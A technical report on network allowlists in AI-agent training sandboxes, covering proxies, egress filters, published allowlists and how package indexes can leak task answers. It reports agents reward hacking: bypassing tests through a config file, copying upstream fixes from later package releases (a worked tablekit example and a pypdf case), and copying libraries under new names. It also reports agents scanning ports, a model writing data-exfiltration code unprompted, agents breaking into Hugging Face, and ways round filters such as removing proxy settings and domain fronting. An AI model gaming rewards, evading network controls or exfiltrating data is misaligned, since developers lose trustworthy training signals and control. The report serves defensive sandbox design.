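# What AI agents in training can still obtain through an allowlisted network connection

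## Network access in agent training and what an allowlist checks

An AI agent is a language model that issues commands and reads the output. With a shell, it can search a codebase, edit files, run programs and install software. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large training operations run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that they delete afterwards.

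Many sandboxes keep some connection to the outside, and traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. Developers often limit the connection with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations with a default rule that refuses all others. Common entries are package indexes (public services that distribute software packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript), code hosts such as GitHub, and documentation sites. Because so many people publish on these services, access to any one of them covers far more material than a single task requires.

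### From container start to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how a coding task moves through the sandbox service that Amazon uses for training. Each task has four parts: an issue, which is a written description of a bug or missing feature; a repository fixed at one commit, the base commit; a task image, which packages the file system and software the project needs; and a set of tests. These tasks usually come from real open-source projects, where somebody has already resolved the issue. The published change, called the upstream fix, is often still on the public internet.

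A worker process in the training job requests a sandbox, and the service starts a container from the task image and checks that it responds. On each of the agent's turns, the model, which runs elsewhere on GPUs, generates a command, the sandbox executes it, and the output goes back to the model. Files and background processes persist between commands. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes were idle for 74–91% of their lifetime, waiting for the model.

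When the agent stops, the training program extracts the agent's changes as a patch, starts a separate sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. It leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests. The test result becomes the reward. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization then compares several attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards the better ones. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called a rollout.

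The reward is usually crude. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small coding models on tasks of this type, gives 1 if every test that should start passing and every test that should keep passing does pass, −1 if the attempt is malformed, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on where the patch came from, so an agent that copied the fix from a website receives the same reward as one that worked it out.

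There are also too many rollouts for people to watch as they happen, so any limit on an agent's network use has to work automatically. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. DeepSeek's platform is larger. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report about 3 million sandboxes a day in a single production unit.

Huang and colleagues divide a sandbox's life into setup, tool calls and tests. During setup, the platform prepares dependencies, tools and initial state, so the commands come from the developers. During tool calls, the agent phase, the model chooses the commands. A network rule that is harmless during setup may be too permissive in the agent phase, so some platforms change the rules between the two.

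Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe such a change in *Avalon-M1*. The company General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 147 environments, or sets of training tasks. Setup runs under one network policy, and the environment switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. The switch is complete only after the proxy, the intermediary server that carries the sandbox's traffic, has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a connection opened during setup could stay open after it was no longer permitted.

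The tests may need a third network arrangement. When Liu and colleagues evaluated an agent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository-level coding tasks, they blocked outbound network access while the agent worked but supplied a proxy for software dependencies during grading.

### Why some of the network stays open

Cutting off the network entirely is the simplest policy, and it works for many tasks because the task image can already hold everything the project needs. Zarov and colleagues did so where they could, but kept some access for tasks that need published packages or pre-trained models, and for setup steps that clone repositories and install dependencies. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Qwen team, calls a complete shutdown unreasonable because agents need a connection to set up environments, read documentation and install additional packages.

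The tests can also depend on the network. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches (the known correct fixes) for 500 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified under several execution conditions. Eleven received a different verdict when the sandbox refused outbound traffic. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in the same benchmark whose tests contact live websites, for example to post a file to a public test server. An agent that solves such a task offline gets no credit, so the training signal is wrong for a reason unrelated to the agent. Before training, Amazon's system now checks that each reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails under the network settings the job will use.

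Practice varies a good deal between projects.

**No network.** *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments in which agents recreate existing applications, runs that work in a Linux network namespace with no external routes. Relays connect the agent only to the local reference application and to the model. Probes then try public internet addresses to confirm that they are unreachable. The project's Android environments lack an equivalent verified filter, so the paper claims only reduced exposure for them, not hard isolation. Amazon's defaults for software-engineering tasks also block all outgoing traffic except local traffic and replies to incoming connections.

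An allowlist permits named destinations and refuses the rest. DeepSeek and General Reasoning both use one. *Let It Flow* (2025), which documents the training system behind an agent model named ROME, describes a proxy that applies a separate outbound access policy to each sandbox. Liu and colleagues allow only a tunnel back to the training program and a package proxy, which is an internal server that fetches packages from public indexes for the sandbox.

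**Open access.** *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, uses a second model to check transcripts for cheating. Its instructions to that model describe a container with unrestricted shell commands and working outbound network access. The Qwen team also left the network open, but added a filter that checks the text of the agent's commands, not the network traffic. The filter blocks any command that contains both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and returns the reason to the agent.

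In *The Missing Half*, a study of safety risks during training, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that several open-source repositories for reinforcement learning on code include no sandboxing. Model-written code then runs with whatever access the training machine has. They add that a sandbox does not necessarily restrict network access, since SandboxFusion, a tool for executing model-written code, permits it by default, and developers may deliberately loosen restrictions when training involves tools.

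These are individual projects, so we can't tell from them how common each practice is. But they show that knowing an agent ran in a sandbox isn't enough to know what network access it had.

### What a network rule can check

Suppose an agent installs one Python library from PyPI. The installer looks up the network address of pypi.org and connects to it on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. It then sets up encryption with the TLS protocol and requests the library's page over the encrypted connection. The page lists the available versions with links to the files, which are stored on a second host. The installer picks a version, downloads it, and repeats the process for every other library that the first one requires. A network rule can act on this exchange at three levels.

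**IP address, port and protocol.** On DeepSeek's platform, the training framework sets permissions by domain or by mirror (a copy of a package index). The paper's example allows PyPI and denies npm. Small programs in the operating system kernel then enforce these permissions by comparing each connection's address, port and protocol with the permitted ones. The check is fast and applies to every program in the sandbox. But large public services often use content delivery networks, where many unrelated sites share the same addresses, so a rule that allows one site may allow others. An internal mirror with its own address avoids this problem, but the filter still cannot check package names, because they are encrypted.

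An allowlist can filter by **host name**. In ordinary encrypted web traffic, the client sends the site's name before encryption begins, and a client using a proxy sends it when requesting a tunnel. A rule can therefore permit pypi.org and refuse another site at the same IP address. Once encryption begins, the filter cannot read the traffic, so it cannot distinguish the library the project needs from any other package on PyPI, or a download from an upload.

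**Path and HTTP method.** The path is the part of a web address after the host name. On a package index, it usually identifies the package and often the version. The method is the type of request, such as GET, which asks for something, or POST and PUT, which normally send something. Both are inside the encrypted tunnel, so a proxy has to decrypt the request to read them. Usually the proxy presents its own certificate, which the sandbox is set up to trust, then reads the request and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. Zarov and colleagues check every request this way. Their policies are ordered lists of allow and deny rules on host, path and method, followed by presets for common package indexes and a final rule that refuses everything else. A refused request immediately returns an error with the reason, so that tools do not hang.

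For the single library download, the three levels compare as follows.

| What a rule would need to establish | Address, port, protocol | Host name | Path and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the destination PyPI? | Only if no other site shares the address | Yes | Yes |
| Which package and version? | No | No | Usually |
| Is the agent fetching or sending? | No; at most the volume in each direction | No; at most the volume in each direction | Largely, from the method |
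| What does the downloaded file contain? | No | No | Not from the request alone |
| Does the task call for this package? | No | No | Only if somebody has written a rule for the task |

The last column includes the word "largely" because a rule that permits only GET restricts outgoing information but doesn't block it completely. The agent chooses the path it requests, and that path can carry a little information out.

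The bottom row matters most for training. A package is an archive of files that its publisher chose, and a well-formed request for a permitted package doesn't show why the agent requested it. By inspecting the path, a developer can write a rule for the particular task, but somebody still has to know which paths lead to the answer.

### Proxy settings do not confine an agent

All of this assumes that the traffic passes through the filter. Developers commonly route it there by setting environment variables inside the sandbox that give programs the proxy's address. Package installers and download tools generally respect these settings, so a developer who tests the setup with them will see every request arrive at the proxy.

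An agent with a shell can remove the proxy settings or run a program that ignores them. As Liu and colleagues write, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." An agent that removes them gains unfiltered access if the sandbox also has a direct route to the internet, but only loses its connection if the network drops every packet not bound for the proxy. In *Arctic-SWE*, the cluster's network layer denies direct outbound traffic, so the agent can reach packages only through the proxy.

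Zarov and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their agents have root access (administrator rights) inside the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, including system libraries and the program that runs their commands. The researchers therefore put the egress rules in the external proxy and in a cluster network policy, where nothing inside the sandbox can change them. Egress rules can also be enforced within the sandbox. Amazon's guard is in the sandbox's own network configuration, but a separate privileged container installs it before the agent starts, and the agent's container cannot alter it.

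Rules outside the agent's reach can still be missing. In a live check of Amazon's system, all six sandboxes labeled "egress-denied" reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software that created them installed the guard. The creation software now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Liu and colleagues check for this kind of fault with a probe at the start of each sandbox. The probe tries to contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which cloud machines can obtain configuration and sometimes credentials, and the rollout fails if anything answers. This detects a policy that never loaded, but it is weaker evidence about whether other destinations are blocked. Probing public addresses, as *RecreationWorld* does, tests that more directly.

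### What an agent could obtain

When the allowlist is enforced, the agent can reach only the permitted destinations. Its remaining opportunity is what it could still obtain through the connection, whether or not it tries. Opportunity has four parts, and an allowlist may severely restrict one while barely affecting another.

The most immediate thing an agent can obtain is **answers to the task**. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, distinguishes two behaviours in coding transcripts. In one, the agent retrieves an explicit solution, such as the diff of a pull request (a proposed change on a code host). In the other, it searches outside sources, such as issue trackers, web pages and package archives, for information specific to the fix. Both are reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. The answer to one bug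 seldom helps much with another, so this opportunity disappears when the task changes.

**General-purpose code and data**, such as software libraries, datasets and the weights of trained models, are useful across tasks. An agent that has to build a text classifier may legitimately download a pre-trained model, but the allowlist rule that allows this may also allow downloads of thousands of other models on the same host.

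**Storage and communication** concern what leaves the sandbox or survives it. Deleting a sandbox normally erases everything the agent made, and separate rollouts have no contact with one another. A destination that accepts uploads, or keeps a record of requests that others can read, weakens both limits. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence on whether models in training would send data out at all. They trained models on ordinary programming problems while a system prompt supplied invented background, for example about a secret file. When the prompt gave only background, with no hint to act on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote code that sent data to an external server in every case and every run, and Qwen3-8B never did. The prompts were artificial and few, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training, but it shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can do this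 without being instructed to.

Finally, agents can **reach further systems**, because permitted destinations and the infrastructure around the sandbox have connections and weaknesses of their own. Huang and colleagues report that agents on DeepSeek's platform scanned ports and services to find mirrors they could reach. At Amazon, a check found that sandboxes with blocked outbound traffic required no credentials for incoming connections, so an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands in them. An intruder with such access to a grading sandbox could have changed the reward. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

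An allowlist permits or refuses destinations, which does not separate the packages an agent needs from those that give it more than it needs. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in version 2.1 of a library whose tests require a second, unrelated library. The agent needs to install the second library, but installing version 2.2 of the first may give it the fix. Both downloads use the same command and come from the same index, and only the path visibly differs.

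The instructions for *FrogNano*'s checking model draw the same distinction for a repository's history, where a single command can display commits from before and after the base commit. They count reading the earlier commits as normal debugging and reading the later fix as a leak. In both cases the standard is what the task requires, and someone who knows the task has to set it. Even then, the answer will not always be clear. The Qwen team lists reading documentation among an agent's legitimate needs, while *The Verification Horizon* counts a web page that contains the fix as an external lookup, and a project's release notes can be both documentation and a page that contains the fix.

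## What common allowlists contain and how much one domain name admits

Published allowlist entries are available for two of the training systems described so far. For Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues wrote presets for PyPI, npm, Go modules, Ubuntu's packages, Rust's packages and compilers, and the servers that deliver files for Hugging Face. Huang and colleagues give only the sample request that permits PyPI and denies npm. The container image in that sample is named after Sphinx, a documentation tool written in Python, so the permission fits the language of the task. The sample shows what a developer can specify on DeepSeek's platform, but not which allowlists DeepSeek uses in training.

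Companies that offer coding agents publish much longer allowlists, which show what access developers consider normal for a working agent. These lists are not evidence of how anyone trained a model, since a company can train under stricter or looser rules than it uses in its products.

The products differ in how much access they give by default. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, when it runs in OpenAI's cloud, has full internet access during setup and none in the agent phase unless the user turns it on. The user can then choose "Common dependencies", a preset of 71 domains listed in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Anthropic's Claude Code starts with "Trusted", a list of about 200 entries published in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. GitHub's Copilot agent also has a recommended list on by default, and GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist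 reference, includes every host on it.

Docker makes sandboxes for running coding agents on a developer's own machine. Docker's *Local policy* lists three presets: open access, a "Balanced" allowlist, and no access. Docker describes the Balanced list by category, and *Network Policy*, a page from a community workshop, names some of the services in each category.

| Destination | Avalon-M1 presets (training) | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot | Docker Balanced |
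|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI and npm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linux packages | Ubuntu | Six distributions | Ubuntu, NixOS, Oracle Linux | Eight distributions | Ubuntu, Debian, Alpine |
| Container images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code hosts | No | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and others | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and others | GitHub's file servers | GitHub, GitLab |
| Cloud platforms | No | azure.com | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Mostly single storage accounts | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others |
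| Hugging Face files | Yes | No | No | No | Not stated |
| AI services | No | None by name | Anthropic's own | None by name | Several providers |

Only the training presets are known to include Hugging Face's file servers, although other lists allow some model weights through other hosts, such as download.pytorch.org on Copilot's list. The training presets leave out code hosts and cloud platforms, but an environment can add its own rules for them. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, written for a separate product that runs agents inside automated workflows, describes a design closer to DeepSeek's. In GitHub's design, the default covers basic infrastructure, and the developer allows or blocks ecosystems such as Python by name.

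Agreement among the product lists is weaker evidence than it looks that agents need the listed domains, because developers seem to carry over entries from earlier lists at least as often as they check whether an agent needs them. The preset for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, consists of the 71 Codex entries plus amazonaws.com and aws.amazon.com. The Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Kiro lists all still contain jcenter.bintray.com, the address of a Java package index that stopped accepting uploads in 2021.

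### Who can publish at a permitted destination

A network filter identifies the server, but the files on it come from whoever is allowed to publish there. Only the Node.js project can publish on nodejs.org. Debian's packages come from maintainers the project has approved. Anyone who registers an account can upload a package to PyPI, and nobody reviews it first.

None of the companies sorts its list this way, so the grouping of the Codex preset below is a judgment about each service. It classifies each entry by the most open service that developer tools ordinarily download from at that domain or its subdomains. A subdomain is a longer name under the same domain, such as files.pythonhosted.org under pythonhosted.org.

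| Who can publish | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | 23 | anaconda.com, apt.llvm.org, continuum.io, dot.net, dotnet.microsoft.com, google.com, hashicorp.com, java.com, java.net, json-schema.org, k8s.io, mcr.microsoft.com, microsoft.com, nodejs.org, oracle.com, packages.microsoft.com, pypa.io, ruby-lang.org, rubyonrails.org, rustup.rs, rvm.io, spring.io, swift.org |
| Reviewed maintainers or contributors | 8 | alpinelinux.org, archlinux.org, centos.org, debian.org, eclipse.org, fedoraproject.org, json.schemastore.org, ubuntu.com |
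| Any account holder: package indexes | 27 | apache.org, bower.io, cocoapods.org, cpan.org, crates.io, golang.org, goproxy.io, gradle.org, haskell.org, hex.pm, jcenter.bintray.com, maven.org, metacpan.org, npmjs.com, npmjs.org, nuget.org, packagecloud.io, packagist.org, pkg.go.dev, ppa.launchpad.net, pub.dev, pypi.org, pypi.python.org, pythonhosted.org, rubyforge.org, rubygems.org, yarnpkg.com |
| Any account holder: code hosts | 6 | bitbucket.org, github.com, githubusercontent.com, gitlab.com, launchpad.net, sourceforge.net |
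| Any account holder: container registries | 5 | docker.com, docker.io, gcr.io, ghcr.io, quay.io |
| Any account holder: developer platforms | 2 | azure.com, visualstudio.com |

That makes 23 entries for operators, 8 for reviewed contributors and 40 (56% of the list) for account holders. The 40 names cover fewer than 40 services, because PyPI and npm each account for three of them. At least two of the names, jcenter.bintray.com and rubyforge.org, belong to services that no longer accept new uploads.

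Some placements are debatable. The Perl and Haskell indexes approve new accounts by hand, and Gradle, a build tool, checks a plugin's first submission. Counting that as review would move four entries (cpan.org, metacpan.org, haskell.org and gradle.org) and leave 36 open to strangers. But google.com also covers Google Docs and Google Sites if the entry includes subdomains, and archlinux.org covers a repository of build scripts that any registered user can add to. Adding those two to the original 40 gives 42. On any of these counts, about half the list or more is open to strangers, and a single name such as github.com holds far more material than all the operator-only sites together.

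A short allowlist can be as open as a long one. Five of the seven kinds of file in the Avalon-M1 presets come from services where any account holder can publish: PyPI, npm, Go modules, Rust packages and Hugging Face. The other two, Ubuntu's packages and Rust's compilers, do not. DeepSeek's sample allows only PyPI, where any account holder can publish.

### How one name covers many publishers

What a plain domain name covers depends on the product. When a Copilot customer adds a domain to the allowlist, GitHub permits that domain and every subdomain. When Codex runs on a developer's own machine with its network proxy on, a plain name matches only itself, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives separate wildcard patterns for subdomains. A plain name in Kiro's custom lists also matches only itself, but a leading dot adds the subdomains. The same list may therefore admit more or fewer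 hosts when a team copies it from one product to another.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether the entries in its cloud preset cover subdomains. They probably do, because Python's installer downloads packages from files.pythonhosted.org, and the preset lists pythonhosted.org but not that subdomain. But then four entries would be redundant, including packages.microsoft.com, which microsoft.com would already cover.

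Under a subdomain rule, the entry apache.org admits both the Apache Software Foundation's website and repo.maven.apache.org, the default address from which the Java build tool Maven downloads packages. That address serves Maven Central, an index with packages from thousands of unrelated publishers. The Claude Code and Copilot allowlists both name this subdomain explicitly, under Java package managers.

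**Cloud domains** are even broader, because providers give their customers names under the provider's own domain. The Claude Code list contains *.amazonaws.com, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. Amazon's storage buckets (named containers for files) and rented servers have names of this form, so the rule permits connections to a bucket or server that a stranger has just created, as well as to whatever development services Anthropic meant to allow.

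GitHub's list has narrower rules for the same clouds. It admits one named bucket at Amazon, 22 named storage accounts at Microsoft, and four paths on Google's storage host, each of which identifies a single bucket, such as the one for Dart packages. Vercel, which also runs sandboxes, says users can apply its domain policies to set separate rules for individual Amazon buckets. The Claude Code list and Docker's Balanced list instead admit all of *.googleapis.com. Since version 0.35.0, Docker's list has also admitted every account on Microsoft's file storage service. Docker warns that *.googleapis.com covers many services beyond AI and advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

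Even a named account can contain many people's files. Of the 22 Microsoft accounts on GitHub's list, 20 store output from GitHub Actions, an automation service that any GitHub user can use.

**Content delivery networks** serve many sites from shared addresses, so a filter that compares only addresses, as DeepSeek's does, can admit more than the intended site. GitHub's list contains debian.map.fastlydns.net, a name on the delivery network Fastly that leads to Debian's packages. An address rule for this name would also admit any other Fastly customer at the same address. A host-name filter avoids this only if the client requests the same site it announced. Docker cautions that a client may announce a permitted site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting. Several large delivery networks now reject such mismatches, and a proxy that decrypts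 requests can also catch them.

### What even a broad list leaves out

These lists leave out nearly all of the web. The Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Kiro lists contain no news site, encyclopedia or social network. They also omit Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum; Read the Docs, where many Python projects keep their manuals; and payment processors such as Stripe and PayPal. However, the Claude Code list does include portal.azure.com, where Microsoft's customers buy and manage cloud services.

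An agent can't reach most sign-up pages for the same reason, but it can often reach those of the listed services. A host-name rule covers a whole site, so an agent that can open PyPI's website can also open its registration page. Registration normally requires a confirmed e-mail address. No list has an entry specifically for a mail provider, but the google.com entry in the Codex preset includes Gmail if it covers subdomains. The Claude Code list includes Google's and Microsoft's sign-in hosts, presumably so that cloud tools can log in. An agent would still need credentials or have to pass these services' checks on new accounts.

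These allowlists exclude AI services less reliably than any other category. The Codex preset lists none, but it allows azure.com, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models at addresses under that domain. The Claude Code list includes Anthropic's API and the claude.ai website, and its two large wildcards cover Google's and Amazon's model services. Docker's Balanced list permits AI providers on purpose, because the agent in the sandbox usually depends on a model that runs elsewhere. The workshop page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Cursor and Perplexity.

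These services normally require a key, so an agent can't use them just because it is allowed to connect. Docker keeps keys out of the sandbox by having a proxy on the developer's machine add them to outgoing requests. This prevents the agent from reading or copying a key, but the agent can still use any service for which the proxy supplies one, without having the key itself.

Some content reaches an agent without passing through the allowlist. Codex's web search tool works even when the agent's commands have no network access, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. Claude Code's connectors to outside services run through Anthropic's servers, so their hosts don't have to be on the allowlist. GitHub's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts from its shell, so it doesn't cover setup steps or separate tool servers. Avalon-M1's agents likewise have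 web search and page fetching tools alongside the shell, where the egress presets apply.

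## What package indexes let an agent obtain

All the allowlists compared above permit PyPI and npm, because most software projects need other people's packages. Anyone can download a package from a public index without an account, so an agent can obtain whatever publishers have put into their packages. This includes libraries, whole programs, datasets, and the answers to many training tasks.

### From a package name to running code

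*Repo2RLEnv*, an experimental program that turns code repositories into tasks for training and testing agents, is a package on PyPI. Release 0.8.2.post3 has two files and takes five steps to install.

1. The installer requests the page for the name "repo2rlenv" from what PyPI calls the index API, or simple repository API. The response lists the files of every release, each with a link and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents.
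2. The installer rules out releases that need a different version of Python or conflict with the user's other requirements. It normally picks the newest of the rest, but a user can also name an exact version.
3. It chooses a file within the release. Here, one file is a wheel (208.6 kB), an archive that is ready to use. The other is a source distribution (164.5 kB), which the installer would first have to build. As pypackaging-native's *The multiple purposes of PyPI* explains, wheels cover selected platforms, while a source distribution can serve any platform.
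4. It downloads the file and compares its hash with the listed one. A match proves only that this is the file the index listed.
5. It repeats these steps for every package that this one requires, and unpacks them all into the directory where Python looks for libraries.

An agent can also download a package without installing it. A wheel is an ordinary zip file, so the agent can open it and read the code as text.

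In some ecosystems, installation also runs the publisher's code. Building a Python source distribution can run the publisher's build script, though a wheel normally runs nothing until a program imports it. Rust packages may contain build scripts and procedural macros that run during compilation. Zarov and colleagues prohibit both in tasks where an agent must write Rust software from scratch, because they can bring in code the agent didn't write. Go has no such hooks, so downloading and compiling a Go module does not execute it.

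npm ran install scripts automatically until July 2026. A package could include scripts to run before, during or after its installation, and npm ran them for every dependency, along with any build of native code. Since version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm runs them only if the user has explicitly allowed them. Dependencies that come from a Git repository or an arbitrary web address now need permission too. As GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains, npm records the approved scripts in package.json, a file in the project's own directory.

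The new defaults protect users from package publishers. They hardly restrict an agent looking for a particular package, because if it has a shell, it can edit package.json or run the downloaded code itself. They also have no effect in a sandbox with an older version of npm, which may well be in the image if the task was built from a commit several years old.

### What an index checks

When somebody uploads a file to PyPI, the server checks that the archive and its description are correctly formatted and that the account may publish under the package's name. It doesn't check what the code does, or whether the archive contains code at all. The first account to publish under an unused name normally becomes its owner.

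PyPI has separate rules for accounts (*Terms of Service*, 2025), content (*Acceptable Use Policy*) and size (*Storage Limits*). npm puts its main rules in one set of open-source terms, last updated in March 2022.

| | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | A human with a valid e-mail address and a username; a real name is optional | Anyone aged 13 or over with a valid e-mail address |
| Default size limits | 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project; more on request | None in the terms |
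| Forbidden content | Malware, code that hides its function, spam, "off-topic" material | Malware, names held in reserve, anything that doesn't work as a package |
| Use as storage | No explicit rule, but PyPI may limit excessive use | No use as a "general purpose database" |
| Responsibility for content | The uploader; the operator may remove it | The uploader; the operator may remove it |

npm's rule on form is stricter than PyPI's. A package there cannot simply be an image, a film or a text document. But the rule concerns whether the archive works as a package, and a publisher can satisfy it by putting the same file next to a few lines of code.

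Both operators check for malicious code to some extent. An npm policy of July 2026 covers legitimate security tools that automated scanners can mistake for malware. npm's terms allow it to review content but don't promise that it will. PyPI has little capacity for manual review. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit* reports that project creation has risen 3.1-fold since 2024 and upload volume 3.5-fold, while PyPI has funding for one full-time safety engineer.

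Most recent improvements concern package ownership. According to the same recap, adoption of trusted publishing has risen from about 10% to about 30%. With trusted publishing, a project uploads through an automated workflow that PyPI can identify, so it doesn't have to store a long-lived credential. This makes it harder to publish under someone else's name, but an attacker may still get into the workflow itself. In March 2026 attackers compromised the popular packages LiteLLM and Telnyx through a security scanner that both projects ran in their automation.

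PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to its post *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). This stops an intruder from slipping malware into a version that many people already trust. The rule will affect few projects. PyPI's staff found that only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days after it came out. The rule doesn't affect new versions, which is where fixes for old bugs appear.

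Publishing a package is much harder for an agent than downloading one, because the agent would need an account or somebody's upload credential, and PyPI forbids bots from registering accounts. An allowlist that names only PyPI's download hosts also blocks uploads, which go to a separate host, upload.pypi.org. npm uses the same host for uploads and downloads, so blocking only uploads requires a filter that checks the request method.

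### Programs, data and model weights

PyPI distributes many programs that are not written in Python. In *Use of PyPI as a generic storage platform for binaries*, a 2026 discussion among Python developers, participants list the build system CMake, the search tool ripgrep and a compiler for the language Zig. A new tool that wraps any compiled Go program as a Python wheel prompted the discussion. Donald Stufft, a PyPI maintainer, wrote that PyPI had no official position. In an informal check, the maintainers had broadly agreed that a package is acceptable if it benefits the Python community, and that they would probably discourage using PyPI merely as a substitute for a general software installer.

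The written rules are little help in applying that test. Until February 2025, PyPI's *Terms of Use* restricted uploads to Python packages and related information. The current policy excludes "off-topic" material without defining it. The chair of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, replied in *Use of PyPI as a generic storage platform for binaries* that a clear line is hard to draw because nobody disputes the value of packages such as CMake. The chair added that the foundation's board was working on clearer guidance.

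An agent that can reach only PyPI can still obtain many of the tools a developer uses. If the task image has no compiler, the agent can install one, such as the Zig package, which compiles C as well as Zig.

**Datasets** are also common, because many libraries need data to work. Dampfkraft's *Distributing Large Files with PyPI Packages* describes two Japanese-language examples. The package unidic-lite contains a dictionary, and posuto contains postal-code data. The postal-code data takes up 75 MB as text but only 3 MB compressed, so a limit on file size only loosely limits the amount of information.

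Some packages contain model weights. PyPI's instructions for requesting more space list small pre-trained models among the usual reasons for raising a package's file limit to as much as 200 MiB. At two bytes per parameter, the default limit of 100 MB is enough for a model with about 50 million parameters. A project that used its whole 10 GB allowance could hold about 5 billion parameters in 100 files, although PyPI might well intervene against one that did this without a good reason.

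People have already split large files in this way. A participant in *Removing quota limits on PyPI*, another developers' discussion, explains that the quotas exist because users uploaded films and pirated software as packages, cut into pieces that each fit under the limit. These users were human, and PyPI treats such uploads as abuse, but they show that a correctly formatted archive with a legitimate owner can contain any data within the size limit.

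Ordinary libraries give agents too much help on training tasks that require writing a known kind of program from scratch. In several of Avalon-M1's environments, agents must write programs such as a database engine or a C compiler this way. During training, Zarov and colleagues found that an agent had made a Markdown parser by copying a library from the Go installation into its own source code under a new name. That library was already in the sandbox, but with an open package index, an agent could find a finished implementation of almost anything these tasks require. This is one reason the researchers build the submitted Rust programs offline and check where each component came from.

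### How a later release gives away the answer

Most repository tasks ask for a change to existing code, and the useful package for these tasks is usually the project itself. If the maintainers have released a new version since the upstream fix, the fix is also on the package index. The example below uses an invented Python library, tablekit, which exports spreadsheets.

| Date | Event | Newest version on PyPI |
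|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | The maintainers release version 3.4.0 | 3.4.0 |
| 18 March 2025 | A user reports that exported times lose their time zone | 3.4.0 |
| 2 April 2025 | A maintainer merges a six-line fix and two new tests | 3.4.0 |
| 20 April 2025 | Version 3.4.1 comes out with the fix and three unrelated changes | 3.4.1 |
| 9 June 2025 | Version 3.5.0 comes out with a rewritten export module | 3.5.0 |
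| 10 February 2026 | A developer turns the report into a training task | 3.5.0 |

The developer sets the repository to the commit just before the fix, deletes all later history and withholds the two new tests for grading. PyPI stays accessible so that the agent can install tablekit's dependencies.

The agent queries the index for tablekit and sees three versions. It downloads 3.4.1, unpacks it in a temporary directory and compares the files with those in the repository. It finds four changes, and the wording of the bug report makes clear which one concerns time zones. The agent copies the six lines of that change into the repository. Both withheld tests pass, and the rollout earns full reward.

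The fix is easier to find in version 3.4.1 than in 3.5.0, where it is inside a rewritten module. The source distribution may also be more useful than the wheel, because maintainers often include a project's tests only in the source distribution. If tablekit's source distribution has them, the agent can get the two tests that decide its reward and run them before it submits.

Installing the new version would not have worked under Amazon's grading procedure, which applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the original image. The agent has to move the fix into the repository's own files. An agent can also obtain the fix by accident while installing an ordinary test dependency. Suppose tablekit's tests need a plugin whose current release requires tablekit 3.5 or later. When the agent installs the plugin, the installer may replace the broken copy of tablekit with a fixed one, and the bug will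 seem to disappear. A careful agent would restore the old version, but the fix would already have been on its disk.

An agent can't always get the fix from a package index. Many applications are never published to one, and a recent fix may not be in any release yet. Some wheels contain compiled machine code instead of source code, and npm packages often contain minified JavaScript that is hard to read. If the next release came a year after the task's commit, the agent has to find a few relevant lines among thousands of changed ones. This can still be easier than solving the task, because the agent can use the bug report to narrow the search.

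### The pypdf case

An agent used this route on a *Repo2RLEnv* task involving pypdf, a Python library for reading and editing PDF files. The agent had no web access and could not read the repository's later history, but it could install packages, and it took the fixed release of pypdf from the index. Adithya S Kolavi of Hugging Face described the case in 2026.

This is one agent and one library, so it establishes that the route works in practice and doesn't indicate how often agents take it.

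*Repo2RLEnv* has nine methods for making tasks, and they differ in where an agent can find the answer. Several start from merged pull requests or individual commits, like the tablekit example. Another looks up published security flaws and finds the commits that fixed them. An agent hardly has to search for the answers to these security tasks, because PyPI's data about a release can include its known vulnerabilities and the versions that fix them.

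Two of the methods create problems that no maintainer ever had to fix. One inserts a bug into working code. The other removes a function, has a language model write tests for it, and uses the original function as the reference solution. Even so, the project's maintainers have usually published the undamaged code, often in a release from before the task existed. An agent that downloads the release matching its repository can compare the two and see what the task's creator changed. Hiding later releases would not prevent this.

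### Go modules and the route back to the code host

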